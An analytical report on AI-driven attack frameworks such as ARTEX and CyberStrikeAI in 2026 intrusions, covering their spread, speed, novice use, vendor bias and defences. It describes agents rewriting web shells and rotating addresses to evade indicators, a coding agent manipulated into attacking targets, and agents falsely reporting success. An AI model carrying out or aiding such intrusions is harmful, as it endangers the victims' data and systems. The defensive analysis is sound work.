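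TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports on the Censys count and says that at least a tenth of the installations were used alongside other malicious tools. "Leaked" is inaccurate, because the program's author gave it away. The figure of a tenth is more useful, because somebody who has installed ARTEX alongside software for controlling victims' machines has prepared for more than a scan. But security testers imitate criminals in their work and install much of the same software, so even these servers did not all belong to attackers.

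The servers' activity is better evidence. Between 9 and 23 November, Shadowserver's honeypots, which are decoy machines placed around the world, recorded more than 10,000 events from more than 80 addresses that it had identified as running an AI attack framework. Nobody had hired the operators to test these honeypots, so at least some of them were probing machines without permission, and most were probably doing so on purpose.

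Dividing 80 by 4,200 gives about 2%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of installations used for attacks, partly because the two numbers cover different periods. The 80 addresses accumulated over two weeks, while the 4,200 installations were online on a single day. Many other installations came and went during those two weeks, and an attacker using one of them could be counted in the 80 but not in the 4,200.

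More seriously, a honeypot records only the attackers who find it. Suppose that 100 consoles are online. Students and researchers run 60 of them against practice machines, spies with a short list of targets run 30, and thieves who try every address they can find run the last 10. The honeypots would record only the thieves, so an estimate based on them would put the share of consoles used for attacks at 10% instead of 40%.

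Attackers can also hide the connection between a console and its traffic. The person who attacked the Korean banks used many addresses to disguise where the traffic came from, so honeypots would have recorded those addresses instead of the console's. Some consoles may also have been wrongly linked to attacks, because a different program on the same server sent the traffic or a researcher scanned a honeypot by mistake. Missed attackers are probably the larger error, but the honeypot data do not show how much larger.

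Shadowserver's result is best treated as a minimum. Dozens of servers with these frameworks were sending unauthorized traffic in mid-November, and the total number used for attacks of any kind was probably much higher. The average of about 125 events per address is low for software that can make hundreds of requests in a few minutes, as would be expected if the decoys received only a small part of each attacker's traffic.

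### Whether the withdrawal backfired

The Hacker News says that withdrawing ARTEX was supposed to slow the tool's spread but had the opposite effect. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the developers withdrew the code, and 90% of the consoles in Intezer's data first appeared after 8 October.

That comparison leaves out September. Intezer found 831 consoles that appeared before the withdrawal. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, so that month can account for only about 45 of them, and July, when ARTEX was barely public, probably accounts for no more. Most of the rest must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, at an average of roughly 140 a week. The weekly number of new consoles had therefore risen more than tenfold before Autumn-27 withdrew the code.

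News coverage better explains much of the later growth. News of the Korean thefts broke eight days before Autumn-27 withdrew the code, and CrowdStrike named ARTEX one day before the withdrawal. Weekly figures can't separate the effects of two events a day apart. The withdrawal also became a news story, so part of its effect would have come from publicity.

Coverage continued for weeks. On 23 October, *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported on the Storm-0940 campaign. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered the group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, which had targeted more than 200 organizations. At nine of them, it was confirmed to have gone further after breaking in. Criminals who read such stories learned the tool's name, that it worked and that established spies trusted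 it. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November. A week later, people were making a new fork of the English translation every two minutes. The developers had withdrawn the code six weeks before that rush, so the withdrawal is unlikely to have caused it.

The English translation is the best evidence that the withdrawal backfired to some extent. It appeared on the day the original was withdrawn, and whoever published it may have been reacting to the withdrawal. But roughly four in five of the consoles with readable titles were in Chinese, so the translation can't explain most of the growth. People who wanted the Chinese version must have got it from other copies, but they could have got it from Autumn-27 if the original had stayed up.

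PentestCode tripled in a day while its code was still openly available, which also makes it doubtful that such a jump requires a withdrawal. PentAGI declined in the same week, so interest in AI attack frameworks doesn't lift all of them equally. The Swiss cybersecurity agency said in late November that the number of AI agents reachable from the internet had almost doubled since October, a much smaller increase than in new ARTEX consoles.

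The growth in consoles probably also overstates the growth in attacks. When a hacking tool makes the news, security companies install it to see how it works, as Joensen's firm did. Researchers may therefore have run a larger share of the consoles that appeared after early October than of the few that appeared in August, when hardly anyone had heard of ARTEX. The consoles' short median life is consistent with people trying the software for a week and losing interest, but also with attackers repeatedly moving to new servers.

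Publicity about successful attacks probably caused most of the spread, and the withdrawal added a little to it while doing almost nothing to stop it. Withdrawing the code in August, when few people had a copy, might have worked better, but Autumn-27 may not have known about any abuse by then.

CyberStrikeAI may provide a rough test of whether withdrawing a tool makes people rush to install it. Shadowserver counted about 500 exposed installations three days before ThreatBook removed the code, which gives researchers a baseline for later counts. An increase in December would be hard to interpret, because CISA's alert and Microsoft's analysis of the provider case drew attention to the tool within days of its removal. But if the number stays near 500 despite the withdrawal and the coverage, it will be harder to argue that withdrawals have this effect.

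## Whether the frameworks changed intrusions or only sped them up

Console counts measure how many people have tried these frameworks, but not how the frameworks change attacks. Decipher calls the change a "fundamental shift in pace and adaptability". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the alert of 30 November to which Canada's Cyber Centre contributed, is more restrained. It says attackers can target more organizations, faster and by more routes, but with the same techniques and against the same vulnerabilities.

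CISA has responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert also gives no measurements of speed or scale, so its finding is the judgment of experienced investigators, and outsiders can't check it against data.

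### Old techniques, new victims

The cases support CISA on technique. Uploading a web shell, spraying common passwords and relaying traffic through a compromised server are all much older than language models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to the same view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the exploited weaknesses are "new or novel", and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Dekel and Fakterman tracked campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and also found the attackers' agents using standard tools (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, 2026).

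If the techniques are old, defenses that worked against them should still work. One early case fits that prediction. In January and February 2026, an attacker used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls but gave up on systems with current patches and sensible settings, according to Amazon's investigators.

Fisher's side of the argument is mostly about cost. Suppose a garden center has a forgotten test page on its website that exposes its customers' orders. A skilled criminal would need two days to find and exploit it, and could sell the data for $300. That is too little for two days' work, so the garden center stays safe for years without fixing the flaw. If an agent can do the same work for $5, the garden center becomes worth attacking, even though the flaw and the technique haven't changed.

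The NCSC accepts this point, warning, in Martin's account, that a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit at scale weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Claudia Plattner, Germany's top cybersecurity official, warned of an "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous attacks become available at bargain prices.

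"Adaptability" also has some support, because a framework can keep running like a script while applying some of a person's judgment. The NCSC says the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. It calls the result "an uplift in capability", which is compatible with its statement that the tools are old, because attackers could already do each of these things but few could do them all at once against hundreds of targets.

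CISA is therefore comparing lists of techniques and flaws, while Fisher is comparing how attackers behave. Their real disagreement is over Fisher's claim that the frameworks are redefining the "complexity" of what happens after entry, because that implies attackers can now carry out kinds of attack they couldn't before.

There is a little evidence that the frameworks changed intrusions rather than only sped them up. Italy's cybersecurity agency saw agents write malicious code on the spot to get past security tools, according to Otto. Attackers have always tried to evade those tools, but most of them used to lack the time to write fresh code for a particular victim. Google has also reported blocking what it called the first known zero-day exploit developed with AI help, according to a summary on Feedbagel's news aggregation page *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage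 campaign*. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This is only one exploit, and using AI to write an exploit is easier than having a framework discover a new flaw in the middle of an attack.

The internet provider's case shows a weakness in CISA's wording. The attacker got in through a flaw in custom software. That type of flaw is decades old, but each custom application has its own instances, which no outside company will patch. CISA's statement about unchanged vulnerabilities is true of the types of flaw, but it would be less reassuring if agents turned out to be good at finding individual flaws that nobody had looked for.

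Officials have used language as strong as Fisher's, but mostly about AI models and not about the frameworks. In mid-2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said they expected frontier AI to fundamentally transform both attack and defense within months. About a week after describing the weaknesses as familiar, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC may not have changed its mind, since Haigh's post is about the progress of frontier models and the earlier one was about what attackers were already doing with frameworks.

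The two subjects may not stay separate for long, because an operator can connect a better model to an old framework by changing its settings. CISA's finding describes attacks up to November 2026 well, but it could soon be out of date. For now, "fundamental" seems fair for organizations like the garden center, whose main protection was that attackers didn't have time to target them. The word is too strong for a well-defended bank, which faces the same kinds of attack as before, but more often.

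### Speed against what baseline

Human attackers were already fast in 2024, before ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI existed, so the provider's figures are less remarkable than they sound. Security companies measure "breakout time", which is how long an attacker takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds.

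The attacker in the provider case had shells on three neighboring servers within 13 minutes of the first recovered command. That is much faster than CrowdStrike's 2024 average, but about 15 times as long as its 2024 record. The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike counts from the break-in, and adding the unrecorded time before the first recovered command could make the provider case slower than the average.

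The median time to exfiltration is even easier to misuse. According to AI CERTS's *UK Issues Stark AI Cyber Warning on Faster Attacks*, Palo Alto Networks puts it at two days, down from nine. The provider's seven minutes don't show that AI made data theft 400 times faster, because they end at a query, and a single striking case will nearly always be faster than a median. Most of the fall from nine days to two seems likely to have come before the frameworks. If so, attackers were already getting much faster for other reasons, and comparing 2026 with earlier years would credit AI with some of that improvement.

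A fair comparison would measure the time between the same two events in both groups. It would include failed attempts, since an agent that breaks into one network in ten minutes but spends a week failing to break into nine others isn't fast. The networks would have to be similar, because an attacker can cross a network with no internal barriers in minutes by any method. The comparison would also need all the cases an investigator handled in some period, since the provider case became public partly because it was remarkable.

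Researchers could learn most of this by giving the same 40 practice networks to two groups of equally experienced testers, one with a framework and one with ordinary scripts, and timing both. The second group should have scripts because attackers had already automated much of their work before 2026, and a comparison with testers typing every command would overstate the frameworks' advantage.

There is better evidence that the frameworks let attackers reach more targets than that they sped up any single attack. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that in the VAPOR PANDA campaign, a human operator directed agents against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, or about 18 new organizations a day. The agents shared their findings, changed route when blocked, and avoided machines with good security software. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents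 against organizations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in September, a financially motivated attacker used a multi-agent framework to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

Targeting an organization is much easier than making progress inside its network. The Hacker News reported nine confirmed cases of follow-up activity, which is under 5% of VAPOR PANDA's targets. The true number may be higher, since investigators can't see into every victim's network. But nine organizations in 11 days would still be a lot for one operator working by hand.

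For decades, attackers have been able to write a program that tries one flaw on every machine on the internet. Such a program does the same thing to each victim, and a person has to decide which ones are worth a closer look. The frameworks do some of that closer work, so an attacker can now give many victims individual attention. This is probably the most important practical change, and both CISA's "scale" and Fisher's "adaptability" describe part of it.

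That attention costs money. Trent reports that in one of the VAPOR PANDA intrusions the agents used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (the units of text a model reads) on planning alone. That would cost $140 at ten cents per million tokens, or $4,200 at $3 per million. A spy agency could easily pay either amount, but it wouldn't make sense for a thief to spend either on the garden center, so the smallest organizations may face only the cheap first pass for a while.

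### Whether novices can now do it

The FBI thinks people with little technical skill can now attempt complex operations. Cisco Talos agrees that the frameworks lower the skill threshold, and says ARTEX shortens work that might have taken a skilled team hours or days. The Italian agency described a system of six agents, one that assigns the work and five that do it. According to Otto's summary, the agency concluded that less experienced attackers can now reach a level of power that traditional hacking rarely achieved.

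Many of the named users don't fit this picture, since groups such as Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet were skilled long before ARTEX. But this is weak evidence about novices, because Microsoft can name only groups it has followed for some time. A list of such groups would be full of experienced attackers even if most users were beginners.

People who watch beginners use the frameworks are less impressed. Ian Gray, vice president of intelligence at the security company Flashpoint, told Otto that the frameworks are free but criminals are "still figuring out" how to run them. On Russian-language forums, some ask for tutors or offer to work for nothing to learn, which suggests that running the frameworks takes more than typing in a goal and waiting.

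Cisco's *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) has more direct evidence, from logs of what attackers typed into coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. The sophistication of the work varied widely with the user's own knowledge. A framework like ARTEX supplies more of the plan than a coding assistant does, so the user's knowledge may matter less. It probably still matters when the agents report a success that didn't happen, because a novice is more likely to believe them.

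Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also connected the danger to skill, warning about the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record. Whitehouse was discussing finding hidden flaws, which is harder than trying known ones, so the remark doesn't rule out novices using frameworks for simpler attacks.

The firewall campaign of early 2026 is a good test because it was very large and fairly easy. A Russian-speaking attacker compromised Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Rafati reports in Cyberwarzone that the attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages open to the internet, without needing an unknown flaw. Rafati concludes that AI can extend a campaign far beyond its operator's skill, while Amazon's investigators found that the attacker repeatedly failed on anything but the simplest routes.

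Both observations make sense if "complex" can mean either large or difficult. One person with modest skills can now run an operation that once would have needed a team to keep track of it. There is less evidence that such a person can take over a well-protected network. The attacker in South Korea got into several large banks, and the questions to Claude about selling the data suggest inexperience in that trade. But CrowdStrike suspects a security researcher, who would hardly be a technical novice.

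Gray is watching for hosted services that would run the framework for a fee. Criminals already sell ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) this way, and many of the buyers couldn't have written it. If somebody offers the same for AI attack frameworks, attackers will need less help from the tutors, and the claim about novices will be much easier to believe. Until then, the frameworks probably help novices no more than they help experienced attackers, who know what to ask for and can tell when an agent has gone wrong.

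### When the age began

In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. CISA's alert describes much the same thing happening slightly earlier than forecast.

The first famous case came to light in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking roughly thirty targets around the world. Anthropic had detected suspicious activity in mid-September, and some of the attacks succeeded. It stressed that the AI had carried out attacks as well as giving advice. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, responded that the gain was in speed and scale, and that it would mostly help attackers who care more about "hacking everything" than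 about staying hidden. CISA and the NCSC made much the same argument a year later.

The spies had adapted a general coding agent, but by early 2026 attackers could download a finished framework. The security company Team Cymru investigated CyberStrikeAI's part in the FortiGate campaign, which Amazon described in February. Rafati puts the tool at the center of that campaign, used together with Claude and DeepSeek, and identifies its developer as someone in China using the name Ed1s0nZ. If Rafati is right about the tool's role, a criminal had used CyberStrikeAI on a large scale about ten months before Decipher's article, and well before ThreatBook bought it.

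In March 2026, however, Microsoft wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use agentic AI on a large scale, because the technology was too unreliable and operationally risky. Attackers still mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, such as phishing emails. During lateral movement, AI helped them analyze what they had found and choose a route, but it didn't automate the movement itself.

Microsoft's statement seems to conflict with the recent FortiGate campaign, but Microsoft may have meant that few groups were using agents, and that campaign was one attacker with 600 easy victims. Microsoft later described six groups using ARTEX and eight intrusions that probably involved AI. A change in what one company reports is better evidence than a difference between two companies' reports, because different companies may see different victims and use different definitions. The change in Microsoft's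 reports suggests that something changed between March and the autumn.

Warnings came before most of the cases. In June, Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), said frontier AI was changing the threat fast enough to demand action, but that ordinary good practice was still the best defense. On 4 August, when ARTEX had been public for only a few weeks, Biasini wrote that the era of attackers using agents had effectively arrived.

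The cases multiplied from September. The NCSC dates its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to that month, when the Storm-0940 campaign also began and the Korean thefts came to light. In October, attackers reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission, and VAPOR PANDA began its 11-day campaign. On 3 November, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covered that campaign and Kaspersky's investigation of attacks that used CyberStrikeAI. Both tools in Fisher's article had therefore been reported as attackers' tools a month before it appeared. Ten days later, Cisco Talos called the frameworks "the new reality".

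Decipher had published *Inside an AI-Powered Global Intrusion Campaign* on 25 November. The same week, Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent had helped with the intrusion, with victims in at least two sectors, according to Otto. Countries were recognizing the same development at different times.

Intrusions run with AI attack frameworks were therefore recognized in December 2026, but their arrival is best dated to September and October, with smaller or isolated forerunners going back to September 2025. Part of the autumn's increase may come from better detection, because investigators who know what ARTEX's traffic and task labels look like will find attacks they would have missed in July. Better detection can't explain all of it, since the Korean banks would have noticed the loss of their customers' data whatever tool the thief used.

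In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By the end of that month, CISA and the Swiss had both reported incidents at operators of critical infrastructure, so the warning, taken literally, was already out of date. It may, however, have concerned attacks that shut services down, which would be far more serious than a break-in at the operator's office.

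### Who supplies the evidence

Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Palo Alto Networks lists 15 of its own products and services at the top of Dekel and Fakterman's article. Microsoft's March post describes the threat, then recommends Defender, Purview, Security Copilot and a new dashboard for AI risks. In TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an executive at the software company GitLab argues that attackers have the advantage and that defenders need agents of their own. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, agrees that AI will probably favor attackers in the short term, but considers autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on.

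Commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases a company publishes, and which adjectives it uses, than which facts it reports. Microsoft would gain little by inventing an eight-second timeout, and a false account would embarrass it if the victim or another investigator contradicted it. But companies have little reason to publish long articles about agents that tried many networks and failed to get into any. The published cases therefore make the frameworks look more successful than they are.

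Commercial interest doesn't always lead vendors to raise alarm. Microsoft said in March that agentic attacks were not yet common, though a more frightening statement might have sold more software. Governments have some interest in the answer too. If the techniques are unchanged, the advice that CISA and the NCSC have given for years is still correct. That conclusion is convenient for both agencies, but it is probably true.

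Among the named commentators, Horne, Chismon and Uren come closest to being sceptics, but none of them dismisses the threat. They accept that there are more attacks but doubt that the attacks are new in kind. CISA could do more than any vendor to settle how much has changed, because it has nothing to sell and handles all sorts of intrusions. It could publish the share of its 2026 cases that involved a framework, and how long attackers took with and without one.

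## What detects and stops these intrusions

Defenders' existing tools can recognize much of the agents' activity because the agents mostly use old techniques. Recognizing it within minutes, while the attacker's software and addresses keep changing, is harder.

### Why lists of indicators go out of date

The Hacker News argues that a list of indicators of compromise is a weak defense against ARTEX, though security teams usually ask for one to load into their firewalls and monitoring systems when an attack tool makes the news. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so victims won't find a copy of it on their own machines. They can find only what the agents leave behind, such as log entries, web shells and remote-control programs. These files have digital fingerprints, but changing a single character of a web shell changes its fingerprint, and an agent can easily write a new web shell for each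 victim.

Blocking addresses also helps only briefly. In the 184 operators' builds that ReversingLabs traced to 11 forks, agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes and changed the label that identifies the visitor's browser with each burst of password spraying. If a security team needs an hour to find and block each address, and the attacker needs five minutes to replace it, the attacker loses about five minutes in every 65. With a sample this large, these are less likely to be one operator's habits. However, some of the builds may belong to researchers, so 184 is not a count of attacks.

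Blocking the consoles would not help much, because the agents' traffic can reach a victim through other addresses, as it did in South Korea. Researchers can find many of the consoles, since about three-quarters of the exposed ones kept ARTEX's default port (the numbered channel on which a server accepts connections).

Old indicators are still useful for searching old logs. A company that learns in December of an address an attacker used in October can search its October logs for that address, but it can't expect the same address to appear in the next attack.

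### Behavior that carries over between frameworks

Defenders can instead look for what an attacker does. Someone who breaks in through a website can change IP address in minutes, but still has to make the web server run commands. This is true whether the attacker uses ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI or PentAGI, or types the commands by hand, so a rule that detects the web server running them doesn't depend on the name of the tool.

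At the internet provider, the earliest such sign was probably the web application starting a shell, the program through which an operating system accepts typed commands. An application that displays customer accounts rarely needs to do this. ThreatRoundup, in its summary of Microsoft's analysis, advises treating any shell started by PHP, Java or Node.js as an incident until someone has shown that it is harmless. The seven similar intrusions also began in applications of these kinds, so this rule might have caught all eight. It will sometimes raise false alarms, because some websites use a shell to resize photographs or produce PDF invoices. Those commands tend to be the same every day, so an administrator can list them as exceptions.

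ThreatRoundup also suggests looking for applications that open files containing passwords or keys. This is less helpful on its own, because the provider's application had to read its database settings to work normally. An application that suddenly opens an administrator's private key is much more suspicious.

Bursts of activity are another sign, and CISA recommends watching for them and for disabled security tools. Huntress reported more than 270 commands an hour, a rate that would stand out on most web servers. The FBI describes attackers testing what stolen cloud credentials allowed them to do, in checks that each took less than a second. But backup programs, software updates and administrators' scripts also work in bursts. So do the coding agents that many companies now use, which run a command, read the error and try again much as an attacker's agent does. A burst is therefore better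 evidence when it comes from an account or server that has never produced one.

A third sign is a server that starts relaying traffic for its neighbors or accepting connections on a new port. ThreatRoundup recommends an alert for both. Companies use their own relays, and installing new software often opens a port, so the alert needs a list of the machines expected to do either. At the provider, the alert would have come too late to prevent the first queries, but it could have exposed the route that other compromised machines were using to reach the attacker.

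Sign-ins can also reveal an agent. The Hacker News mentions attempts spaced exactly one second apart, which no person would keep up for long. But a phone with an outdated password or a badly configured backup job might produce the same pattern, and an attacker can avoid it by adding random delays. An application that grants itself new credentials is a better sign, because Storm-0940 relied on this to keep its access in the ConnectWise campaign. The usual innocent explanation is routine renewal, which the application's owner should be able to confirm.

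Detection also depends on collecting the right records. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026), a guide for people who search logs for intruders, says the ConnectWise campaign took place almost entirely in cloud accounts and applications. A customer with excellent security software on every laptop could therefore have missed it. The guide recommends checking both the sign-in records of applications and people and any changes to their permissions and credentials.

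With their analysis of the provider case, Maniath and Jasmin published searches that customers of Microsoft's security software can use to look for similar behavior in their own records. The searches will need adjusting for each company, because activity that is normal at one, such as nightly backups, can resemble an intrusion at another.

### Noisy, but quick

ARTEX's noisy activity may set off alerts, but the FBI warns that its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar view from Amazon executives, who say that the software often leaves signs a defender could recognize, but that the people using it can still act fast and pass for ordinary users.

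An attack that is obvious across many tenants can be hard to notice within one. Storm-0940 made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against more than 2,250 tenants, an average of about 1.3 per tenant per minute. Microsoft could see the full volume, but a single customer would have seen a familiar backup program signing in about once a minute, which is easy to overlook.

Even an obvious alert doesn't stop an intrusion until somebody acts on it. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, who writes that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour. With an hour's delay, an alert on the provider's first recovered command would have led to action about 53 minutes after the attacker began querying subscriber records.

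The FBI is therefore right that noise gives limited protection against the first theft. However, the provider's attacker was active for hours, and copying a large database usually takes longer than reading a few records. A team that responded after an hour would have been too late to stop the first queries but might still have prevented most of the damage.

### Containment at the provider

ThreatRoundup's first piece of advice is to contain the suspicious server before investigating it. This usually means cutting its network connections but leaving it running so that investigators can examine its memory. If the provider had isolated the first server within five minutes of the first recovered command, the attacker would probably not have reached the subscriber records from it. Isolation after ten minutes would have been too late to protect those records but could still have prevented some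 of the spread. Deleting the first web shell would have achieved much less, because the attacker was opening other routes at the same time.

The next step is to replace every database password, key and other credential that the application could read, including those in files the attacker isn't known to have opened, since logs may be incomplete. This should wait until the attacker no longer controls the server, because otherwise they can read the new passwords too. Replacing credentials would not have stopped the queries at seven minutes, but it would have kept the attacker from using the copied passwords later.

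ThreatRoundup then recommends that databases accept connections only from the application servers that need them. This would not have stopped the first queries in the theft of subscriber records, because they came through the application's own code on a server that was allowed to connect. The restriction could only have stopped direct connections to the database from other compromised servers.

The provider would have had to limit what the application's database account could do to stop the queries themselves. An account that can only fetch one customer's record at a time can still support a customer website, but it can't count every subscriber or combine whole tables, which the attacker did. Giving each account only the permissions it needs is called least privilege, and CISA recommends it for programs as well as people.

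The last measure is to let servers connect only to approved outside destinations. The provider seems to have had some protection of this kind, but one server that could still connect out was enough to defeat the protection for the others.

Blocking unnecessary traffic between the web servers, which CISA calls segmentation, would have helped more. It could have kept the attacker from uploading shells to neighboring servers and using one of them as a relay. Segmenting an old network takes some effort because administrators often discover which servers need to communicate only when something stops working.

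### What CISA recommends

In its alert, CISA combines such measures with more general ones and advises organizations to use several layers of defense because any one may fail. The provider and ConnectWise cases illustrate this risk.

| Recommendation | At the internet provider | For ConnectWise's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Put fewer systems on the internet | Useful only if the application didn't need to be public | Removing an unused backup application would have closed the route |
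| Install security updates by order of risk | No ready-made update for a flaw in custom software | Little use against stolen credentials |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | The attacker came in through the application | The attacker signed in as a program |
| Least privilege | Could have limited the queries | Could have limited changes to accounts |
| Protected central logs | A record the attacker couldn't easily delete | A record of unusual sign-ins |

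Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a physical security key, requires proof that an attacker can't obtain through a fake login page. It would have made little difference in these two cases because no person was signing in. It is much more useful against the password spraying that Storm-0940 often uses and the credential stuffing suspected in South Korea, if the organization also removes older sign-in methods that bypass it, as CISA advises.

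CISA advises fixing the most dangerous vulnerabilities first and considering removing any system that can't be updated soon. At a conference in early December, Amazon's cloud division and the security vendor Miggo said that attackers now need only hours to exploit a flaw, according to Stevens (2026), in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*. They advised companies to block the attack by some other means first and install the update afterwards. For example, a company might configure its firewall to reject the kind of request that triggers the flaw. Such a rule can miss a variation of the attack, so it is only a temporary substitute for fixing the software.

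Roth wants organizations to reduce their exposure more drastically by limiting what is reachable to the functions people need for their work, an approach he calls "defensive minimalism". He reasons that agents have time to examine custom applications, forgotten subdomains, old versions of code and archived copies of a website. An organization often can't remove an archived copy that somebody else keeps, but it can replace any password that appeared there.

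CISA's advice on response is the most relevant to speed. CISA recommends authorizing specific people in advance to carry out containment measures that the organization has already approved and tested. An employee who sees a web server start a shell at 3 a.m. can then isolate the server without finding a manager first. CISA also wants teams to rehearse collecting evidence, which they can easily destroy by restarting or reinstalling a machine in a hurry.

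*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, the bureau's six-step program, on 1 December. One of its aims is to get reports of possible intrusions more quickly to people who can respond, which is likely to help later victims more than the first.

None of this advice is new. Martin summarizes the British view as a smaller margin for error for organizations that neglect the basics.

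### Where defenses held

In the clearest success, described in the FBI's alert, endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked ARTEX users' attempts to reach domain controllers. The attempts included using stolen login tickets and scrambled passwords in place of actual passwords. Penetration testers and criminals have used these methods for years, so security software can recognize them even when an AI agent tries them faster.

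This was only a partial success, since the attackers had already got into the network. It was still valuable, because an attacker who controls a domain controller can usually control every Windows account in the organization.

Some attackers using ARTEX also looked for machines without such software, and VAPOR PANDA's agents avoided well-protected ones. They wouldn't do this if the protection had no effect, but it means a company with the software on 95% of its machines may still find the intruder on the other 5%. Finding and covering those machines is probably a better use of money than buying a second product for machines that already have one.

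Other defenses held with less publicity, including properly updated firewalls in the campaign of early 2026 and perhaps the defenses of the Korean banks Woori and NH NongHyup. It isn't clear what protected the two banks, and the attacker may have moved on to easier targets. Companies rarely announce failed attacks, so there are probably many more cases than anyone has counted.

### Automated response

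The blocked attempts to reach domain controllers are also the best evidence for automated response. Endpoint protection normally stops a known technique as it happens, without needing a language model or a person's approval.

Cisco Talos thinks the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify, assess and stop an attack in time, and that AI could greatly increase the speed and scale of the defenders' response. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that turns an article about a threat into checks for exposure, detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This could save a security team days of preparation, but it is a vendor's claim about its own product, and preparing for an attack is different from stopping one in progress.

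NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says agents have a lot of potential for defense, but cautions that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One difference is that mistakes can have worse consequences for defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a victim's server loses a target, but if a hospital's own agent isolates the wrong server, doctors may lose access to patients' records.

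Suppose a company has 200 web servers, and a rule that detects unexpected shells raises a false alarm on each one once every 100 days. A person can check the resulting two false alarms a day. If the rule automatically isolated the server each time, the company would take two healthy servers offline every day. Requiring a second sign, such as the application opening a private key, might remove 49 out of 50 false alarms. The company would then wrongly isolate one server every 25 days, which many businesses could accept to get a response within seconds. But the stricter rule would miss some attacks, including any in which the intruder took only the database password that the application reads every day.
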